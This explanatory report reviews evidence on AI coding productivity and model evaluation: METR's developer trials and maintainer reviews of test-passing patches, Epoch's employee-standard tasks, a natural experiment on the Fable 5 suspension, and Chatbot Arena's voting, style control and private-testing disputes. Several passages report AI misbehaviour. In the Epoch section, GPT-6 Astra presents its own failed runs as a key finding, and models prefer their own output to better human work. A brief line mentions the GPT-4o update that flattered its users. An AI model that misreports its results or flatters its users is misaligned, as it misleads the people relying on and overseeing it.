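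Working three times as fast means taking 67% less time. The returning developers in METR's second experiment took 18% less, and the favourable end of their interval was only 38%. Newer tools, different tasks and the tasks that developers held back could explain part of the difference, but people may also still be overestimating the benefit. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

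METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects they lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, people can correct for the illusion once they know about it, although they may also overcorrect. As of May 2026, METR knew of no study besides that trial that had compared felt and measured gains for the same people, so nobody knows how large the gap is with current tools.

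Records of people's work don't solve the problem either. METR (2026) used transcripts from Claude Code to estimate how much faster seven of its technical staff completed tasks with the tool. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher who did the analysis thinks the true increase in productivity is much smaller, because a tenfold time saving on the tasks people give to AI doesn't mean they produce ten times as much value.

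### Working code that people understand less well

Even when an assistant saves time and produces better code, its user may lose something that neither measure includes. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The other half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

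The researchers scored each game against 15 rules, such as whether the page announced the winner. They then asked each student 12 questions about their own code, showing them only short extracts of it. Some questions tested memory, and others tested whether the student knew what a piece of code was for or what would happen if it changed. Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game using only the chatbot.

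Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When they had to extend it without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and that advantage came from starting with a more complete game. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent group did worse.

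Unlike METR's developers, these students noticed the drawback. Those who used the agent rated their own understanding lower, and their ratings correlated with their test results. One student who rarely checked the agent's changes knew that this would be "detrimental in the long run". The agent group still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. The chatbot group also preferred an agent for next time, rating it 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7, although being able to switch between the two scored slightly higher.

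The preference may be reasonable, since a student who wants a game for one evening may never need to understand the code. But someone who has to maintain the code for years might also give the agent the highest rating on the first day.

Because the chatbot was deliberately restrictive, the experiment shows what people lose when they stop writing the code themselves, not that an ordinary chatbot is better than an agent. How people used the agent may also matter. Those who approved its changes file by file answered about 78% of the questions correctly, compared with about 62% for those who let changes through without reviewing them. But each group had only six or seven people, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web development.

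### More code, with little sign of more finished work

A gain for one programmer can also create work for someone else. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared changes over time at companies that adopted AI tools early with those at companies that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted coding agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more code changes for review.

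The number of completed tasks rose only slightly, by an amount that was not statistically significant. Chen and Stratton can rule out a rise of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become larger, which could have hidden an increase in output. The delay came during review, when another programmer checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

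Companies chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised trial. The comparison could be misleading if early adopters were already changing in other ways. The pattern does fit a task in which writing is only half the work. An agent can make the writing much faster, but a colleague still has to read the result and decide whether to accept it.

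## Finished work judged by the people who would accept it

Maintainers of open-source projects choose which contributed changes to accept, employers decide whether to publish what their employees hand in, and programmers working on their own projects decide for themselves what is good enough to use. Researchers have checked AI work against each of these standards. Maintainers sent back most of the code they saw, while developers working with an AI assistant kept more than 90% of theirs.

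### Maintainers and patches that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR compared test results on SWE-bench Verified with the opinions of people who maintain the projects its tasks come from. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

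The four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers either accepted each change to be merged into the project's code or asked for revisions, as in an ordinary review. METR didn't tell them which changes came from a model, though they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style.

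METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found only one where a valid patch had failed.

Even good code can get a rejection from a strict reviewer. To find out how often this happens, METR mixed in 47 patches that human programmers had written and that the projects had really merged at the time. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR took this as the baseline and divided every model's result by it:

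adjusted merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

If the maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. Benchmark scores need no such adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. Dividing by the acceptance rate for human patches assumes that maintainers are equally likely to reject a good patch whether a model or a human wrote it. That seems reasonable, since they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a mergeable change on average, so many of their objections must have concerned finishing touches.

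The models' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores after the adjustment, and 34.9 points lower without it. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so the maintainers would have merged a patch for about 21% of all tasks, or 31% after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

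The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. The gap would shrink to about 17 points with a baseline of 54% and widen to about 30 with one of 80%. It also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so one person's strictness may explain part of the gap there.

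Maintainers rejected some test-passing patches because the code didn't properly fix the issue or broke something else. More thorough tests could catch many of those faults. Maintainers rejected other patches for poor quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. These quality problems are closer to workflow fit, because other people will have to read and maintain the code for years.

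From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly changed, but many more patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. This raised the benchmark score, although a maintainer would still have had to ask for changes to those patches. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, which may have been enough to change its time-horizon rank.

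| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon, judged by tests | Time horizon, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last on the maintainers' decisions, alongside a model more than a year older. METR is confident about the overall drop between the two columns, but it warns that the individual figures are unstable because the tasks vary too little in length to support precise estimates. The change in ranking is therefore only tentative evidence that maintainers and tests can rank models differently.

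METR also found that merge rates were improving more slowly than benchmark scores, by 9.6 points a year, but it calls this weak evidence. When the calculation includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, which could easily be due to chance.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model submitted one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor would usually revise and resubmit. Better instructions, for example on a project's conventions, might also have prevented many rejections. The study shows how often a first draft that passes the tests still needs work, much of which the models might have been able to do themselves.

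The maintainers favoured the models by ignoring missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. The setup was also unrealistic in ways that could help or hurt the models, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks they normally rely on.

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has tried holding models to the standard it sets for its own staff. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the first attempt, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his own work and counted a task as done only if he would use the result.

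All three failed. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the rebuilt site's predictions were far from the real model's. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a newsletter, then invented the footnotes.

For the remaining task, writing an article from supplied data, Ho let Claude Opus 4.5 revise its draft, a chance METR's models never had. He sent it about forty comments over two rounds. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and he decided that rewriting the article from scratch would be easier. Feedback doesn't always make a draft acceptable, although this was one article by one older model, and Ho was judging it against his own way of writing.

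Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026 the test had grown to 11 tasks and six models. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each task has a rubric, which lists the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The score is the share of those requirements that the model's output meets. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

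The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it.

A model that scores 65% on a task may save less than 65% of the work. Suppose a research task has 20 requirements and the model meets 13, all to do with format, background and tidy code. If the other seven include choosing a sensible experiment and interpreting it correctly, a person may have to start again.

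In one of Epoch's examples, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Epoch supplied many samples of its graphic style, and Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information to read easily. An Epoch designer's version was clean and simple. A test of the chart's underlying numbers would miss this lack of clarity.

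Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try and staff now partly automate it. Removing such tasks helps keep the test useful, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work models can do. If evaluators drop each task once a model masters it, scores will stay below 100% however good the models become.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. A buyer who looked only at the index would have had little reason to prefer either.

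The index was a good guide for the previous versions of the two models, however. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two models also tied on Epoch's tasks.

The November gap fits the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra from reviewers such as Mowshowitz, who found it very clever but bad at working out what a user wanted. But there were only 11 tasks, so a 47-point lead on four of them, with ties on the rest, would produce an average lead of 17 points. All the tasks come from one organisation with its own house style, and staff who are asked whether a machine can do their job may be unusually strict graders. A law firm or a school could easily find a different gap between the two models.

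Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this preference has no reason to keep improving its draft, which may help explain why Hong found that models relied on their first attempts in research tasks. The same preference makes human grading harder to replace. If Epoch had asked the same models to score their own work, the scores would probably have been too high. A rubric alone might not have prevented this, because somebody still has to judge whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running.

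A client paying for freelance work sets a similarly high standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index first appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%. With better supporting software, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

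### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off all access to it until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) treats the suspension as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes one thing for some people much as an experimenter would. Most Fable 5 users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

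Without an event like this, it is hard to separate a model's effect from that of the people who choose it. Among the pull requests Hua studied from seven Wednesdays in July and August, developers merged 91.7% of those that named Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those that named Fable 5. A public ranking by merge rate would therefore have put the older model first. But when Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and could easily have been due to chance. Much of Opus 4.8's lead came from differences between the developers and projects that used each model.

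Claude Code can add a line naming the model to a pull request. Hua used this line to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and a control group of 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 that summer but never Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fable 5 users merged 93% of their pull requests when they had the model and 91% when they didn't. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with the model, such as a public holiday that slowed everyone down. If the control group merged 92% and 91% on the same dates, Fable 5 gets credit only for the extra change:

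(93 − 91) − (92 − 91) = 1 percentage point

Hua applied the same idea to individual pull requests with this equation:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀·P0ᵢₜ + β₁·P1ᵢₜ + β₃·P3ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is 1 if someone merged the pull request that developer i opened on day t within a week, and 0 if not. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers, such as one who always merges everything, and γₜ accounts for anything that affected all developers on the same day. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from the two weeks before the release, the three days of access and the two weeks after access returned. They are always 0 for the control group. The suspension has no term of its own, so each β measures how far a period differs from it. The last term, ε, is the unexplained remainder. Hua averages the two periods with access to get the effect of having Fable 5:

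effect = (β₁ + β₃) / 2

The result is credible only if the two groups' merge rates would have moved in parallel without the suspension. Nobody can observe that directly, but β₀ is a check on it. β₀ compares two periods when no one had Fable 5, so it should be close to zero. It was −2.6 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but larger than the effect Hua was trying to detect.

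The estimated effect of access to Fable 5 on the merge rate was +1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3, which is consistent with a small loss, no effect or a modest gain. Hua repeated the analysis in many ways, and only one version gave a statistically significant result, a gain of 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). That version counted all the developers' pull requests, including those that didn't name a model, and weighted each developer equally.

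With so many versions, one significant result is not surprising. But the weighting matters, because the main estimate mostly reflects people who open many pull requests. Hua accepts that the typical developer may have gained a few points more.

People with access to Fable 5 also did not always use it. Fable 5 users named it in 82% of their pull requests during the first three days, in fewer than 1% during the suspension and in 27% after access returned, when subscribers could at first use no more than half their weekly allowance on it. On average, access raised use by about 54 percentage points. Dividing the effect of access by 0.54 gives an estimated gain of 2.7 points (−2.6 to +8.0) for pull requests that actually used Fable 5.

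### Five upgrades

Because the suspension was short, Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades in 2026. For each one, Hua took the developers who switched and compared their pull requests from the week before the release with those from the week after. The comparisons covered 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests.

| Upgrade | Gain on SWE-bench Pro, in points | Change in merge rate, in points |
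|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | 10.9 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | 4.9 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5 | 10.0 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5 | 10.7 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5 | 18.1 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |

The average of the five changes, weighted toward the more precise estimates, is −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Sonnet 5.5 had the largest benchmark gain and one of the largest falls in merge rate, though none of the individual changes is statistically significant.

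These developers chose when to switch, so the comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the suspension. Among other changes in those weeks, the release of Opus 4.7 coincided with Claude Code's short-lived instruction to keep replies brief. Merge rates also fell slightly among developers who hadn't switched. After subtracting that fall, Hua estimates a change of −1.1 points in the merge rate (−3.1 to +0.9).

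Hua also counted each developer's merged pull requests per week. Those who switched gained 2.4% compared with those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

### How much the null result rules out

The data in Hua's paper do not fully support its title. Hua checked who had merged a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the Fable 5 users. In 95% of cases, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened. A merge here mostly means that the developer considered the work finished.

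For someone building a tool for personal use, that may be the right standard, since the author is also the user. But it is much less strict than the standard METR's maintainers applied. They accepted fewer than 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, while the Fable 5 users merged over 90% of the pull requests they opened. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed, Hua's models were newer, and the developers using them could fix the code before merging it. Still, if Fable 5 wrote cleaner code than Opus 4.8, a strict reviewer might notice the difference, but merge records from authors who accept nearly everything wouldn't show it.

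High merge rates also leave little room for improvement. In the week before an upgrade, the developers who later switched merged 95.0% of their pull requests, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only 5 points. In a slightly larger group covering six upgrades, 84% of the developers had merged all their pull requests, so their rate could only stay the same or fall.

The intervals look less reassuring given how little room there was for improvement. During the suspension, about 8% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests went unmerged. A gain of 4.3 points, the top of Hua's interval, would mean that Fable 5 cut that share roughly in half, so the suspension data can't rule out quite a large reduction in failed work. For the upgrade, the upper limit is 0.2 of the available 5 points, but it rises to 2.5 points when Hua subtracts the change among developers who didn't switch and gives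 every developer equal weight.

Hua was aware of the problem and looked at outcomes with more room to improve. About three-quarters of pull requests were merged within an hour, and access to Fable 5 changed this share by 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8). Of the pull requests that ran automated checks, 19% had failed at least one, so this share had room to fall, but upgrades changed it by only +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0). These results make a large improvement in basic correctness less likely, but they don't measure whether the code was easier to read.

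None of these measures includes the time a developer spends before opening a pull request. If Fable 5 cut an hour's preparation to half an hour, the pull request would look the same in the data. The weekly count would rise if the developer used the saved time to open another one, but many people would spend it in a meeting or go home earlier. Even the weekly count doesn't rule out a gain of up to 10%. The trials that timed people's work found that newer models saved time, and Hua's results don't contradict them.

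A better model may also encourage people to attempt harder work, which is more likely to fail, and this could hide the model's benefits. Suppose a developer who used to merge 19 of 20 simple changes now also attempts five difficult ones and merges four. The merge rate falls from 95% to 92%, although the developer has finished more work, some of it previously out of reach.

Hua found no sign that developers attempted more ambitious work after an upgrade. They didn't write longer descriptions, mention more files or label more of their changes as new features than developers who hadn't switched. But these are crude measures of difficulty, and the size of the changes varied too much to settle the question. Pull requests that named Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines than the same developers' other pull requests, with an interval from 9% fewer to 48% more.

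Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. One piece of evidence is a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half of whom said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. If Hua is right, Fable 5's extra ability went unused during those weeks but may still have practical value. This explanation would also account for Fable 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 on the Remote Labor Index, where most projects were too hard for either model.

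A yes-or-no standard makes two models look alike if it is so easy that nearly everything passes, as with Hua's developers, or so hard that nothing does, as with Epoch's tasks. Epoch avoids this by giving partial credit, which is how it found a 17-point gap between two models that had both failed every task. METR's maintainers accepted some patches and rejected many others, so their decisions could separate models more easily, but only four maintainers took part.

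A suspension like the one in June would be more informative in projects where a second person has to approve each change. To approximate this, Hua looked separately at pull requests from people with no public connection to the project, expecting someone else to review them. But these contributors had merged 94% of their pull requests themselves too, probably because many had permissions that GitHub's public data doesn't show.

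## Public votes between two anonymous models

Expert reviewers such as METR's four maintainers are scarce. Chatbot Arena, a website that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, avoids the shortage by letting anyone judge. Visitors send their own prompts to two unnamed models and, after one or more turns, vote for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

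Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask users to choose between two answers because it is hard to make a large crowd follow the same grading rubric. Their site opened in April 2023, and by January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

### From votes to a ranking

Ranking the models by their plain win rates would be unfair to those that happened to face strong opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model m a strength ξₘ and assumes that the chance of m beating another model, k, depends only on the difference between their strengths:

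P(m beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₖ − ξₘ))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The published scores use the scale of Elo, a chess rating system that the site used at first. On that scale, a model with a lead of d points has an expected win rate of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the win rate is 1/1.56, or about 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
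|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The method can also compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This works only if preferences are consistent across pairs of models, which they may not be if, for example, voters compared A and B mostly on coding questions and B and C mostly on poems.

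Unlike a static benchmark, the site gets new prompts every day, so a model can't do well just by memorising an answer key. Voters can also reward clarity, tone or humour. Chiang and colleagues found that public votes agreed well with expert judgments.

Nobody records why a voter preferred one answer. Suppose someone asks for help with a letter to a landlord and votes for one of the two answers. That answer may have been more polite or shorter, or it may have cited a law, possibly a nonexistent one, that the other answer didn't mention. The voter also chooses before sending the letter, so the vote can't reflect whether the letter worked.

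Users also interact with the models less than the design allows. The conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least 70% of them ended after a single prompt, and most votes reflect a first impression of one reply from each model.

### Length and formatting

In 2024 the site's operators tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length, the feature is

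z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes a 20-word difference matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 words (z = 0.33 in size) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The expected result then depends on the models' strengths plus a style term:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γz))

The calculation estimates γ, the effect of length, from the votes. Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 1 and that two equally strong models write answers of 600 and 400 words. Then z is 0.2 and the longer answer wins 55% of the time, which would look like a 35-point lead. The operators call their method style control. It attributes those 35 points to length and scores the models as equal.

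Length mattered far more than the other features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The operators of the site, by then called LMArena, later added a similar adjustment for emotionally expressive answers. A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

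Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't prove that length itself wins votes. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so the adjustment may discount some of that improvement as style. They propose a randomised trial to address this.

Even a perfect adjustment for formatting would not produce the right ranking for everyone. Headings and lists help people find one step in a set of instructions, so a ranking that removes the effect of formatting leaves out information useful to them. The adjusted ranking suits people who think voters gave formatting too much weight.

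### Llama 4 and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on LMArena. Users were confused because they found it worse than some lower-ranked models, according to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, which differed from the one available to users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's contests for public inspection and added the publicly available version to the site.

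Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release, and that Google had tested ten between January and March. A company could see the scores of all its variants and publish only the best.

Part of the benefit of entering several versions of a model and keeping the best score is luck. If a company enters 27 copies of the same model, and chance in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the model's true score. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

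LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise.

The two sides also disagree about how large the benefit is. In a summary of their findings, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but their main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objects that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to a win rate of just under 52%, and says this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

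New votes remove the luck, but a company still benefits from choosing between variants that really differ. It can use private testing to find the version Arena's voters like best, and that version should keep its lead after release. According to The Decoder, LMArena argued that it is good if testing helps companies fit their models to the preferences of millions of people. That argument holds if people vote for what will serve them well, but the GPT-4o update that flattered its users is a reason to doubt that they always do.

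Access to the site's prompts and votes may also help companies train models to win there. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the experiment did not measure a gain in human votes.

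Cohere and LMArena both have an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and its researchers began the study after one of their models seemed to appear in too few contests. LMArena needs the cooperation of the large companies. It denies favouring them and says that, under a policy it published in March 2024, any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. A company that offers a model on the site before releasing it elsewhere must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that it had quietly stopped showing, compared with 47 on the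 official list. But companies can still test several variants and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a strict limit, such as three variants at a time.

The platform changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), and it now also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks as agents. Some of its funding comes from companies it ranks, according to the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. This gives outsiders a good reason to want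 access to the underlying votes, though it doesn't show that the rankings are biased.

### Voters became harder to please

A ranking shows which model people prefer, but even the top model may give answers they consider bad. The "both are bad" button records some of that dissatisfaction. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to study how people's standards change. They analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

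When voters compared the same two models over time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. But the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

A simple model explains how both can be true. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and r the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

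max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better answer. If the answers are worth 6 and 5 out of 10 and r is 5.5, the first answer wins. If r later rises to 7, the voter rejects both, although the first is still better.

The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Across the whole site, the models improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. But voters were about as dissatisfied as before, with "both are bad" making up 19.4% of all votes at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end.

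Chen and colleagues checked that changes to the website and to the language and difficulty of the prompts didn't explain the trend. But the public records include only labels for the prompts, not their text, so people may have asked harder questions in ways the labels missed. The records also identify voters by internet address, which several people may share.

If the explanation is right, users can feel that a model has got worse when only their expectations have changed. Such changes affect direct comparisons less than ratings of a single answer. To test whether a model has declined, evaluators could ask people to compare its new answers with answers saved a few months earlier, without saying which are which.

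### Averaging hides disagreement

Suppose half of all voters prefer model A 80% of the time, and the other half prefer model B 80% of the time. If both groups cast equally many votes, A's overall win rate is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50

If half the votes come from people who choose model A over model B 80% of the time, and the other half from people who choose B 80% of the time, the leaderboard would show a tie. Yet within each group, the preferred model would lead by about 240 points. The ranking also depends on who votes most. If the people who prefer A cast 60% of the votes, A wins 56% of the time and leads by about 42 points, even though no one's preferences have changed.

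Gârbacea and colleagues looked for such disagreements in a public set of Arena votes. Of 13,383 voters, 115 had judged at least 25 pairs of answers. The researchers ranked the models separately for each of these 115 voters and measured how well each ranking matched the overall one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo scores calculated from the same votes.

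They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users. They also suggest that Bradley-Terry scores capture individual taste better than Elo scores, which smooth it out. But having too few votes per user could explain much of the result. These users had asked an average of 59 different questions, and the data covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared in only about six of a user's comparisons. A model that is 100 points better than another still has a 37% chance of winning three or fewer of six direct comparisons.

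Someone who agreed with the crowd about everything would therefore still get a very unreliable personal ranking. Sparse votes are a particular problem for Bradley-Terry scores, because a model that wins its only comparison can get an extreme score, whereas a single vote moved an Elo score by less than 32 points in this study. It would be better to compare the observed correlation with the correlation for simulated voters who share the crowd's preferences and cast equally few votes, rather than with 1. *ChatBench* used this kind of simulation to separate real disagreement from chance.

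Some evidence suggests that the personal rankings contain more than noise. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's scores for the models from the user's topics and writing style. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley-Terry than giving everyone the average scores. However, they measured this improvement on only 18 users and had chosen the design of their prediction program by its results on the same 18, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

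A later paper, *PerSPL* (2026), faced the same shortage of votes. It describes a method for predicting which of two answers a particular person will prefer. After removing ties and setting aside a fifth of each person's votes for testing, its developers found only 38 Arena users with at least 25 votes left for training. The method was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative they tried.

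Grouping similar users is a more practical option. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest separate rankings for, say, people who ask technical questions in formal language and people who chat casually about creative topics. Each group would have enough votes for a stable ranking. People within a group would still differ, but probably less than Arena's voters as a whole.

### Recovering the reasons behind votes

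Researchers have also studied the answers themselves to try to work out what voters were responding to. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) had a language model read pairs of answers and propose traits that set two models apart, such as a more formal tone. LLM judges then decided which answer in each pair showed more of each trait, and a statistical model used those decisions to predict which model had written an answer and which answer the person had preferred.

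In conversations that compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4, Llama came across as friendly, funny and somewhat controversial. Predictions based on these traits were right 80% of the time about which model wrote an answer, but only 61% of the time about which answer people preferred, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' styles clearly differed and were related to the votes, but most of what decided an individual vote remained unexplained. A trait may also predict votes without being the reason for them. For example, friendly answers might win because they also happen to be more complete.

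*Vibe Checker*, by Zhong and colleagues (2025), assumes that programmers care whether code follows their instructions as well as whether it works. A request might limit line length or specify how to handle errors, and a program can check both. The researchers added such instructions to existing coding problems and scored 31 models on tests passed and instructions followed. A combination of the two scores matched human preferences better than either did alone.

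This adds some of what voters reward to a fixed test and gives a developer something specific to fix. But it covers only preferences that someone can write as a rule and check automatically, such as "keep lines under 80 characters", and not broader ones like "make this easy for my colleagues to follow".

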